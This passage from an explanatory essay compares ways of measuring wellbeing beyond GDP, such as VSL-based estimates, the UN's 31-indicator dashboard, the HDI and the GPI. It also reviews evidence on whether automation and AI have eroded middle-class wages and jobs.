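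The fall more likely comes from joining two different series than from a real change in the computer age. Costa and Kahn's estimates cover men aged 18 to 30, while the government uses one figure for everyone. In an earlier essay, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubted that anyone could learn much by extending the series to the present with official figures, because different methods give such different values. Using a 2024 VSL of about $17 million instead of $13.7 million would remove the fall. It's also hard to believe that lifetime wellbeing doubled in the 1960s after rising by only about 12% in the 1950s.

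The interest rate matters even more. The slides include a second version of the calculation, which uses five different rates and assumes the VSL rises in proportion to income.

| Interest rate | Lifetime wellbeing in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate + 1 point (their choice) | 5.1 |
| + 2 points | 2.2 |
| + 3 points | 1.0 |
| + 4 points | 0.4 |

In the final paper, Trammell and Jones give prominence to the last case, in which a rate four points above the Treasury bill rate implies that lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Economists don't agree on the right rate. Shares have paid much more than Treasury bills for most of the past century, and economists have struggled to explain why using standard theory. According to the slides, allowing for risk can also make the growth of wellbeing negative. Other assumptions push the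 result up. The main calculation assumes that people can buy fair annuities, which pay more to savers who live longer. Without them, the rise since 1940 would be 17-fold using Costa and Kahn's estimates, or 13-fold if the VSL follows income.

Time preference, which nobody can observe directly, has a similar effect. In the earlier essay, Trammell used the plain Treasury bill rate and found that lifetime wellbeing in 2024 was 6.7 times its 1940 level if people do not discount the future, and 36 times if they discount it by 2% a year. The rise of more than fivefold is therefore one result from a range that includes a large fall.

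Even a correct figure for the VSL might not reflect how good life is. The VSL measures how much better people think it is to be alive than dead, and that gap could grow because people fear death more. Trammell suggests that people may have stopped believing in heaven, or may now overestimate dangers they once underestimated. He treats the result as a little evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for a large rise in wellbeing. That seems right, because the formula could give the same result in each case.

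### Whose wellbeing, and how soon

Trammell and Jones write as though one typical person made all the choices, so their result doesn't show who gained. The problem gets worse if the VSL rises in proportion to income, as they assume. Suppose everyone affected by Marlow's software has a VSL of 250 times their annual income. The agents lose $1.9 million a year in pay, so their VSLs fall by $475 million in total. Everyone else gains $4 million a year, so their VSLs rise by $1 billion in total. The average VSL rises, so it hides the agents' loss just as GDP does.

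Researchers could in principle apply the formula to each group separately, but they would need to know the VSL and saving behaviour of call-centre workers, for instance, separately from those of shareholders. That would be hard, partly because the pay comparisons cover only people with jobs, so the 30 agents who found no work would drop out of the data just when their lives had changed most. Age differences also make the VSL hard to interpret as a measure of happiness. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, points out that the VSL rises and then falls over a lifetime, while reported happiness falls and then rises. An ageing population could therefore shift the average VSL even if nobody's quality of life at a given age changed.

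Trammell and Jones hope that the VSL will reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses. It might, but probably not soon. Costa and Kahn's estimates are ten years apart. Between new studies, the Department of Transportation updates its figure for changes in prices and earnings, so an official VSL can rise only about as fast as pay, however useful chatbots become. Small errors also matter a lot over short periods, because a one-percentage-point error in VSL growth changes estimated wellbeing growth by a full point. That is tolerable when asking whether wellbeing doubled or quintupled over 84 years, but it would far exceed any plausible effect of AI in a single year.

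GDP figures are available far sooner than the VSL measure. Wolfers (2026), in *GDP Doesn't Count Love*, notes that even the second GDP estimate, based on more complete data, follows only a month after the first. According to City Journal, the VSL measure is unlikely to displace GDP any time soon. For now, its best use is probably to check long-run claims about growth. To judge automation with it, researchers would also need to know how the VSL would have changed without automation.

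## The case for many indicators instead of one

Many statisticians and officials share Trammell's doubt that any single index can replace GDP. They want governments to publish a dashboard of separate indicators, such as life expectancy and the poverty rate, and to read GDP alongside it.

### From one corrected number to a dashboard

Early critics of GDP tried to correct the total. In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) built a "measure of economic welfare" by starting from consumption and adding the value of leisure and unpaid work. They then subtracted spending that people would rather avoid, such as commuting costs, and an amount for the unpleasantness of city life. Their measure grew by 1.1% a year per person between 1929 and 1965, compared with 1.7% for net national product, so they concluded that growth had been real but slower than the accounts showed. But leisure and unpaid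 work made up most of their total, and nobody knew exactly what an hour of either was worth.

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission urged statisticians to "shift emphasis from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being". It recommended looking at household income rather than output, showing how that income is distributed, and covering areas of life such as health, social connections and insecurity. It also wanted present wellbeing measured separately from sustainability. It compared a country to a car, whose driver needs to know both the speed and the fuel left, and wouldn't be helped by a single meter that added the two together.

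Stiglitz later joined the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. UN governments had asked for the group in the 2024 Pact for the Future, and they wanted a "limited" set of indicators that any country could use. The group's 14 members began work in May 2025. Participants at a UN trade conference that October suggested 15 to 20 indicators, and the group published 31 on 7 May 2026.

### The 31 indicators

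| Component | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet (5) | Deaths in conflict; people who felt discriminated against or harassed; women subjected to violence by a partner; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current wellbeing (14) | Household disposable income; labour underutilisation; time spent on unpaid domestic and care work; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; children's reading and mathematics; digital skills; homicides; feeling safe outside after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
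| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; income inequality (the Gini index); poverty; women's hourly pay relative to men's; rural people living near an all-season road; people deprived in several ways at once |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Stock of buildings and machines, after wear; young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

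The last component tracks what a country passes on to its future inhabitants, an idea that wealth-based and environmental accounts develop further.

The group preferred indicators that follow international standards, that many countries already publish and that ordinary readers can understand. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The group chose to include only outcomes and leave out what it calls enablers, such as technology and research, so a country can't improve its dashboard just by adopting AI. This rule makes sense for judging automation, since the question is whether people's lives got better.

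Besides warning against judging AI by GDP alone, the group compares it to the Industrial Revolution, which eventually raised average incomes but only after decades in which living standards stagnated for many people. It thinks AI's effects could be as far-reaching as those of the printing press or the internet, and doubts that any part of its framework will be unaffected. Yet none of the 31 indicators measures AI. The nearest is the share of people with digital skills, and the group admits that this doesn't fully capture who gains and who is at risk. It recommends a standing body of experts to revise the indicators, partly in response to technological change.

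### What the dashboard would pick up from automation

Several indicators would change if companies across a country did what Marlow Broadband did. The table uses the original example, in which 70 agents became carers and 30 found no work.

| Indicator | Effect of Marlow's software | Coverage and age of the data in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour underutilisation | Rises by 30 people | 66% of countries, every year |
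| Household disposable income | Rises, provided owners receive the profits | About 70 to 80 countries |
| Gini index | Rises, if the owners are richer than the agents | 87% of countries, every three years on average |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | Rises, if they own most of Marlow | Most countries, but mainly from models |
| Time on unpaid work | Rises, if the 30 care for relatives | 46% of countries, every five years on average |
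| Trust in other people | Unknown | 56% of countries, latest figures from 2022 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Rise, if the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels | The group lists no gaps |

Labour underutilisation is broader than unemployment because it also counts people who want more hours and people who want a job but are not searching. It would not count the 70 carers, who have each lost $10,000 a year, if they had enough hours. Their loss would show only as a small part of the change in income inequality. The indicator for young people outside work and education would help show the effect if companies stopped hiring school leavers and graduates for jobs that software can do.

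Some indicators are hard to interpret. More time spent on unpaid care could mean that someone lost a job and had little choice, or that machines freed a parent to spend afternoons at home. The dashboard doesn't include leisure, so the four-day week that GDP misses would hardly appear in it either. It also leaves out the value of free services, how much people like their work, and the labour share. If an office worker's job became duller but paid the same, the change would appear only in life satisfaction, if at all.

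The indicator for buildings and machines improves on GDP because it measures the stock after wear. It rises when companies build a data centre full of chips and falls as the chips lose value.

### How an index combines many numbers

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known attempt to reduce several indicators to one figure. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990. It combines life expectancy, schooling and gross national income, which is GDP plus the income that residents receive from abroad, minus what the country pays out to foreigners. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. Each indicator becomes a score from 0 to 1:

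score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The limits are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, 0 and 18 years for the schooling a child can expect, and 0 and 15 years for the average schooling of adults. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores. Income per person runs from $100 to $75,000, and UNDP takes the logarithm of all three income figures, as Jones and Klenow did with consumption. The last step is a geometric mean:

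HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

With a geometric mean, a country cannot fully make up for a very low score in one area. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

The figures for Kuwait and Georgia in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) show how much an index depends on its weights. Kuwaitis are richer and live longer, while Georgians have had far more schooling. The official index weights health, education and income equally. The last row gives education half the weight and the other two a quarter each.

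| 2023 | Kuwait | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.4 years (score 0.929) | 74.5 years (0.838) |
| Expected and average schooling | 15.9 and 7.6 years (0.695) | 16.8 and 12.7 years (0.890) |
| Income per person | $56,612 (0.958) | $20,753 (0.806) |
| HDI, equal weights | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| HDI, half the weight on education | 0.810 | 0.855 |

If health and income share the rest of the weight equally, the two countries tie when education's weight rises from 33% to about 36%, and Georgia leads above that. Nobody could say with confidence that 33% is a better choice than 36%.

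The HDI's $75,000 ceiling on income per person matters more for automation. Nine countries, including Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, were above it in 2023. If AI doubled Singapore's income per person, the country's HDI would not change unless people there also lived longer or spent more years in education. UNDP also publishes a version of the HDI that lowers each score for inequality, which reduces Nepal's by about 30%.

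The Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) takes the other route and measures everything in money. It descends from an index that the economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb published in 1989. That index, as Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) note, already took account of income distribution and the depletion of natural capital. The GPI starts from household consumption, as Nordhaus and Tobin did:

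GPI = consumption ÷ inequality index + unpaid work and other unpriced benefits − social and environmental costs

The inequality index is usually the current Gini index divided by its value in a base year. The Gini runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all. Here is an invented country, with and without a wave of automation:

| Billions of dollars | Without automation | With automation |
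|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 700 | 721 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Consumption after the inequality adjustment | 700 | 687 |
| Unpaid work | +200 | +205 |
| Underemployment, pollution and other costs | −100 | −104 |
| GPI | 800 | 788 |

Consumption is 3% higher with automation, but the GPI is 1.5% lower. Nearly all of the difference comes from dividing consumption by 1.05, the ratio of the two Gini figures. Someone who thought this adjustment too harsh might halve it and divide by 1.025, which would make the GPI about $804 billion and automation a small gain.

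### The dispute over weights

An index that combines several good things sets a rate of exchange between them, which readers rarely see. In the HDI, an extra year of life expectancy raises Benin's score as much as an extra $355 of annual income per person would, and Kuwait's as much as about $6,300 would. The 18-fold difference is a side effect of the formula, and presumably few people at UNDP believe that a year of life is worth that much more in Kuwait.

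The High-Level Expert Group calls equal weighting "essentially arbitrary" and reviews the alternatives. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, for example by giving more weight to indicators that move together, but these patterns don't show what matters to people. Experts or the public can choose the weights, but the weights then depend on who takes part and how the question is asked. Researchers can also infer weights from people's own preferences, for example by estimating how strongly health and income each affect life satisfaction. The third approach has the best justification, since the people whose lives are at stake set the weights, but it is also the hardest to carry out.

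Supporters of indexes reply that GDP has weights too, since it values everything at market prices. Anyone who rejects the HDI because its weights are value judgements should object to GDP as a guide to wellbeing for the same reason. Hulten and Nakamura (2022) warn in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?* that some sources of wellbeing may be impossible to measure accurately. But leaving those sources out gives them a weight of zero, which is probably less accurate than a rough estimate.

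Another defence is that weights often matter little. *Recalculation of the Human Development Index via Multiplicative Data Envelopment Analysis* found that new weights changed countries' ranks, but that the new scores remained strongly correlated with the official ones. Pritchett and Lewis's 100,000 random indices support the same conclusion. Weights matter little when comparing Denmark with Ethiopia, which differ on almost everything, but they do matter for countries as close as Kuwait and Georgia. They probably matter for automation too, because in any one country it is likely to improve some indicators a little and worsen others a little. In such cases, publishing the weight at which the verdict flips, like the 36% above, would be more informative than publishing one score.

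### Late data and missing verdicts

GDP figures take about a month to appear, but several of the group's indicators take two to four years on average. In early 2026, the latest worldwide figures for fine particles in city air were from 2019, and those for biodiversity were from 2014. The latest survey results on trust between people were from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could show little about any effect of AI. The HDI is also slow, since the values UNDP published in May 2025 were for 2023.

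The group wants every indicator updated at least once a year. It sorted the 31 indicators by readiness and put 20 in the top tier, which requires an established method and regular data from at least half of all countries. Even these have large gaps. For example, the figures for partner violence cover only 2018. Delay matters less for some indicators than for others. George Gray Molina of UNDP pointed out at a UN event in July 2026 that safety and happiness change from day to day, while climate and natural capital change over decades. Employment figures, the most urgent for judging automation, come out quickly in most rich countries.

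Even with faster data, it would be unclear what to conclude when indicators conflict. In the Marlow example, disposable income rises while underutilisation, inequality and probably emissions get worse. Counting one improvement against three deteriorations would be a bad way to decide, because it treats the indicators as equally important. The group concedes that a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator rises and another falls. United Nations University argues that a scattered set of indicators tends to become a secondary priority and fail to influence decisions, and it wants one or more headline indexes.

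Defenders of dashboards can say that it is honest not to give a verdict. GDP gives a clear answer about Marlow only because it adds the owners' gains to the agents' losses, and a government that sees the two separately knows that it has unemployed agents to help. Some comparisons also need no weights, because a path that is better on every indicator is better whatever the weights. This will rarely happen with 31 indicators, and it becomes rarer as a government adds more.

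Judging automation by the dashboard also requires 31 estimates of what would have happened without it, rather than the one that GDP requires. Researchers know much less about what drives loneliness or trust than about what drives output, and a fall in trust while AI spread wouldn't be evidence that AI caused it. A headline index wouldn't remove this difficulty.

The group failed to agree on a headline number but described two possibilities. One adjusts household disposable income for inequality. The other also lowers the result for each area, such as health or air quality, where a country falls short of a benchmark like the world median. A country with an inequality-adjusted income of $20,000 per person and a 10% penalty for poor health would score $18,000. The second measure would be a poor guide to what AI does for health in rich countries, because a country already above the benchmark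 can't raise its score by improving further. The group also found that, for many areas, nobody has yet estimated how large people think the penalty should be.

Governments also disagree about how many headline numbers to use. According to the UN (2026), more than 160 governments, organisations and others commented over the summer, and a September paper summarised their comments. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. Talks resumed in November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia, with a plan to hold consultations and then negotiate a General Assembly resolution. Molina had suggested in July that a single index could come later, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

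### Whether any government has changed a decision

The High-Level Expert Group writes that earlier alternatives to GDP have had little influence on policy, partly because laws, budgets and lending rules refer to GDP. Bizikova and colleagues similarly find, from their work with governments, that statistical offices can assemble many of the indicators, but that it is much harder to persuade ministries to use them when deciding on investments.

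Wales is perhaps the clearest case. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the wellbeing of future generations, and created a commissioner to speak for them. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a motorway around the city of Newport that a planning inspector had recommended and the commissioner had opposed. His main reasons were the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, and he could have given both without the law. Still, the law had given opponents of the road an official voice.

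New Zealand's 2019 "Wellbeing Budget" is a better-known example but weaker evidence. The government asked ministers to show how their spending proposals would advance a few wellbeing priorities, and it committed NZ$1.9 billion over five years to mental health. But a public inquiry had called for better mental health care the year before, so the government might have spent much of that money anyway. The government that took office in 2023 dropped the "wellbeing" title from its budgets.

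Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), who led Iceland and Scotland when those countries adopted wellbeing frameworks, make larger claims in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*. Iceland chose 39 indicators, and Jakobsdóttir cites its longer parental leave (six months for each parent, with six weeks transferable) as an example of the approach in practice. Sturgeon lists the Scottish Child Payment, a benefit for poorer families, among the policies that followed Scotland's framework. Neither example shows that the indicators caused the policy, since leaders who care about families might well adopt both.

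Administrative rules may do more than a dashboard. The British Treasury's Green Book, which officials use to appraise public spending, has included guidance on wellbeing since 2021. A department deciding whether to replace its telephone staff with a chatbot could use that guidance to put a value on the time callers lose trying to reach a person. In Marlow's case, callers lost 10,000 hours a year.

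## Whether automation has eroded the middle class

The case for GDP as a guide depends on growth reaching ordinary households, which Pritchett and Lewis observe it usually does. The United States since 1980 is the main counterexample. Real GDP per person grew by roughly 80% between 1980 and 2016, while the real wages of men who had not finished high school fell by about 15%. Many economists blame automation for much of that fall.

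People who say the middle class has eroded may mean that middle-wage jobs have disappeared, that the people who used to do them earn less, or that fewer households have middle incomes. There is strong evidence that the jobs disappeared, fairly strong evidence that automation lowered some people's pay, and mixed evidence on household incomes.

### How automation can lower wages

Economists often study this with a task model, which Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. Production consists of many tasks, and firms give each one to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. The average wage is total pay divided by the number of workers, so by definition:

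average wage = labour share × output per worker

In the simplest version, spending is the same on every task, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Automation lowers this share because machines take over some tasks and workers crowd into the rest (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises output per worker (the productivity effect). Wages rise only if the productivity effect is larger.

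Suppose workers do 60 of 100 tasks, and machines become able to do six of those tasks for 30% less. The labour share falls from 60% to 54%, so output per worker has to rise by 11% to keep wages where they were. Whether output rises that much depends on how many extra machines firms can get.

| Change after automating six tasks | No extra machines | Enough extra machines to bring their rental price back down |
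|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 0% | +33% |
| Output per worker | +1% | +16% |
| Average wage | −9% | +4% |
| Income of the machines' owners | +17% | +33% |

Output rises in both cases, but wages rise only if savers pay for a third more machines. Even with plentiful machines, wages would rise by just 0.6% if the machines were only 5% cheaper than workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" because they displace workers without making production much cheaper.

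New tasks that only people can do raise the labour share, which counteracts the effect of automation. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. According to *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), firms were also automating jobs before 1980, but new tasks and other improvements offset the effect and the labour share stayed stable.

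Some workers can lose pay even if the average wage rises, because machines take over some people's tasks and not others'. Workers whose tasks disappear may then compete for other jobs and hold down pay there. If many companies did what Marlow Broadband did, former call-centre agents might push down the wages of existing carers.

### The loss of routine jobs

Computers and industrial machines were good at routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. Many jobs made up of these tasks paid middling wages. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, found that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew in higher-paid professional and managerial jobs and in lower-paid cleaning, care and food service jobs.

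Whether workers moved into higher- or lower-paid jobs depended largely on education. Autor (2019), in *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, found that those without a college degree moved almost entirely into lower-paid jobs.

### Which groups lost pay

The most influential attempt to measure automation's part in this is *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed each group's average hourly wage from 1980 to 2016. For each group they calculated how much of its work automation had taken over:

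task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how much the group specialises in routine jobs there, relative to the industry's average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

For example, suppose a group earned half its pay in car manufacturing, where the labour share fell by 20%, and was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry's workers overall. If the labour share didn't fall in the other industries where the group worked, its task displacement would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% = 15%. Because an industry's labour share can fall for many reasons, Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran the calculation using only the part of the fall they could predict from the industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and specialised software.

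Task displacement accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure over the period. The result held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for union decline, companies' market power and investment in equipment that doesn't automate tasks. Because the result comes from comparing groups, on its own it shows only that displaced groups did worse than others, not that automation lowered their wages outright. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate that effect. They estimated that automation lowered real wages by 8.8% for men without a high-school diploma and by 2.3% for women without one. It raised total productivity only modestly, so there was little gain to offset the displacement.

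These wage comparisons probably exaggerate how much individuals lost. About a third of American adults over 25 had not finished high school in 1980, compared with about a tenth in 2016. The 2016 group may have been more disadvantaged than the 1980 group, which would lower the group's average wage even if no individual's pay fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison is also observational. Workers in routine factory jobs differed from other workers in many ways, and statistical controls for factors such as union decline depend on the quality of the data.

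### The return on wealth

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied wages, but automation also raises the income of people who own machines, directly or through shares. In standard growth models, the rise in returns on capital is temporary, because higher returns attract new saving until they fall back to their original level. Workers then receive the whole gain, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

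Moll and colleagues assume instead that fortunes don't last. Every year some households lose or spend everything they own, or die without passing it on. Savers have to keep rebuilding the lost fortunes, so capital never becomes plentiful enough to bring returns all the way back down. In the basic version of their model:

return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × α

In one model of automation and wealth, the return on wealth exceeds households' discount rate, which is how much less they value next year's wellbeing than this year's. The gap equals p × σ × α, where p is the chance that a household loses its fortune in a given year, σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 4.5%, σ is 2 and α is 20%, the gap is 1.8 percentage points. If automation raises α to 28%, the gap grows to 2.5 points. Households that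 keep their fortunes then build them up faster, so wealth becomes more concentrated.

The theory can still hold even though interest rates on government debt have fallen since the 1980s, because wealthy investors mostly own businesses and shares, whose returns have risen. They also borrow about 30 cents for every dollar of their own money, so lower interest rates raise what they earn. Allowing for this, Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s.

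They then asked what the long-run effects would be, compared with an economy that did not automate further, if the automation of routine jobs explained the whole rise in capital's share of income, from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014.

| Group | Change due to automation |
|---|---|
| Wages at the 25th percentile | −10% |
| Wages at the 95th percentile | +7% |
| Total income, below the median | −5% to −10% |
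| Total income, 50th to 80th percentile | About 0% |
| Total income, between the top 1% and the top 0.5% | +20% |
| Total income, top 0.1% | +55% |

Total factor productivity rises by only 2%. In a version of the model where savers supply as much capital as firms want, incomes at every level rise by 10% to 18%, so the result depends on the assumption about saving. Moll and colleagues think the evidence suggests that the supply of capital is even more limited than they assumed. They also assume that automation caused the whole fall in the labour share, which probably makes the effects too large, because they acknowledge that companies' growing power to charge more than their costs also contributed.

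The model reproduces about 70% of the actual increase in inequality at the very top. In 1980 the richest tenth of the top 1% received about 35% of that group's income. In the model, automation raises this to about 45%. The model's new top earners mostly live on returns from capital, so data on pay alone would miss many of them.

### Households that moved up

Household data look better for the middle class. The Pew Research Center defines a household as middle-income if its size-adjusted income is between two-thirds and twice the national median. Pew's *The State of the American Middle Class* (Kochhar, 2024) gives the share of Americans in each income group.

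| | 1971 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income | 27% | 30% |
| Middle-income | 61% | 51% |
| Upper-income | 11% | 19% |

The middle class shrank by ten percentage points, while the top grew by eight and the bottom by three, so nearly three-quarters of the net movement was upward. The median income of middle-income households also rose by 60% after inflation between 1970 and 2022. These figures are evidence against the claim that automation impoverished the American middle class.

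But Pew's figures don't rule out serious harm. GDP per person rose by about 150% over those 52 years, while middle-income households' share of all household income fell from 62% to 43%. Many households also kept up by adding a second earner, so their income rose more than hourly pay did, and they gave up time at home. The figures compare the population at two dates rather than following families, so they can't show what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared. For example, a typist's daughter who became a lawyer would count as upward movement even if the typist never recovered from losing her job.

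### After taxes and transfers

Economists also disagree about how much inequality has grown. *Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018) divides all American national income among adults. Average income before tax rose by about 60% between 1980 and 2014. It rose by about 40% for people between the median and the 90th percentile, and by almost nothing for the bottom half. After taxes and transfers, the bottom half gained about 21%, much of it as public health care.

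Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, reached a very different result from similar tax records. They estimated that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose by only 0.2 percentage points between 1962 and 2019, and that real incomes rose in every group. Much of the disagreement concerns income that doesn't appear on tax returns, such as profits that business owners hide from the tax authorities. Auten and Splinter assign less of this income to the richest households. Piketty, Saez and Zucman reject several of their choices, but neither side can observe the missing income directly. Moll and colleagues note that data that add up to national income come "at the cost of numerous imputations".

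If Auten and Splinter are closer to the truth, the rise in top incomes that Moll's model explains was smaller than its builders thought, and the model's predictions for the top are too high. Their result weakens the wage evidence much less, because transfers can make up for a fall in pay without changing what caused it. A government that takes the after-tax figures as proof that automation did no harm might cut the programmes that offset the harm.

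### Trade, unions and policy

American workers faced competition from imports as well as automation. The research on Chinese imports described earlier found large losses of household income in exposed areas. Factories that lost sales to China often employed the same kinds of workers as factories that bought robots.

Studies of single technologies find smaller effects than Acemoglu and Restrepo's broad measure does. Their earlier paper, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimated that one more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.42%. The United States added roughly one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. Robots alone therefore explain little of the change in the wage structure, and most of automation's effect must come from software and other machinery, which are much harder to track.

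Union membership among men in the private sector fell from 34% to 8% between 1973 and 2007. *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Western and Rosenfeld, 2011) attributed about a third of the growth in men's wage inequality, and about a fifth of the growth in women's, to the decline in union membership. Government policy also held down pay at the bottom. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while consumer prices rose by more than 40%.

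Adding these shares together would be a mistake, because some of the effect attributed to unions in one study may be the same effect attributed to machines in another. An employer who can threaten to automate has more bargaining power over a union, and a weak union is less able to slow automation or win workers a share of the savings. Policy can also change how much harm a given machine does, so a finding that automation lowered American wages doesn't mean it must lower wages everywhere.

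### The labour share in 2026

The most quoted recent evidence is the labour share, which fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It fell slightly further in the third quarter.

| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960, the peak | 66.2% |
| Mostly, from 2010 | 54% to 57% |
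| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The early figures in the table come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and the latest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the labour share stayed roughly steady, between 60% and 65%, from the Second World War until early this century. If the labour share were 60% and output were the same, total pay would be about 14% higher than it is now.

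Most of the fall came before generative AI existed, so AI can't have caused it. AI could have contributed to the latest drop, but the productivity figures show no clear surge in automation. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth in the third quarter was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, though quarterly figures are volatile and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated 3.6%.

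Workers have still received little of the recent growth. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%, although part of that gap may come from different price indices for output and pay. In non-financial corporations, labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.8% while profits per unit rose by 18.7%. Employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and corporate profits were a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

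The labour share is a poor measure of the middle class, though. It includes the salaries of chief executives and surgeons, so it could stay constant while ordinary pay fell. It is also a share of gross output, so heavy spending on short-lived chips can lower it without making the owners any richer.

### Young workers and AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for AI's effects on employment in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones, such as nursing aides. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, a figure that a later version put at 16%. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. The declines were largest where people use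 AI to do the work rather than to help with it.

The 13% is relative to unexposed jobs. If employment of young people in those jobs had grown by 5%, their employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by about 9%. The comparison holds constant anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a fall in its sales, but it can't rule out changes that affect junior office jobs in particular. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic stopped doing so.

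Danish evidence makes AI seem a less likely cause. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danish workers, but no link between the decline and whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. Humlum and Vestergaard had earlier surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. They estimated that AI's effect on earnings and hours was close to zero.

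The Danish result weakens the case that AI caused the fall in hiring, but doesn't rule it out. A firm may stop hiring juniors before it has bought any AI, because it expects AI to do their work next year. It may also hire less because it has lost customers to a rival that has automated. In both cases AI would cause the fall in hiring, but the firm's own adoption wouldn't predict it.

Economy-wide data show little effect from AI so far. Karger and colleagues cite Davis (2026), who found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. They also cite Gimbel and colleagues (2025), who found that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable. According to Reuters, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement", though AI may already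 be replacing younger workers in some sectors. Much of this research uses data from 2025 or earlier, when AI was much less capable, so it can't show how the labour market will respond to current systems.

### Why AI may affect different people

Earlier software needed explicit rules, so it replaced clerks and machine operators but not people who wrote reports or gave advice. Generative AI learns from examples and can do much of that work. The jobs most exposed to it are therefore office jobs, many of which require a degree. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* describes scenarios for 2030 from the AI company Anthropic in which job losses fall mainly on white-collar workers.

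AI could help the people whom earlier automation hurt. Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would benefit most. Some evidence for this comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. If AI lets people without a degree do work that used to require one, it could create middle-wage jobs rather than destroy them.

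A tool that makes new customer-support agents almost as good as experienced ones also lets a company run with fewer agents, unless its customers want much more support. That would fit the fall in hiring of young workers. Losing entry-level jobs could do lasting harm even if nobody is dismissed, because people usually reach well-paid jobs through junior ones.

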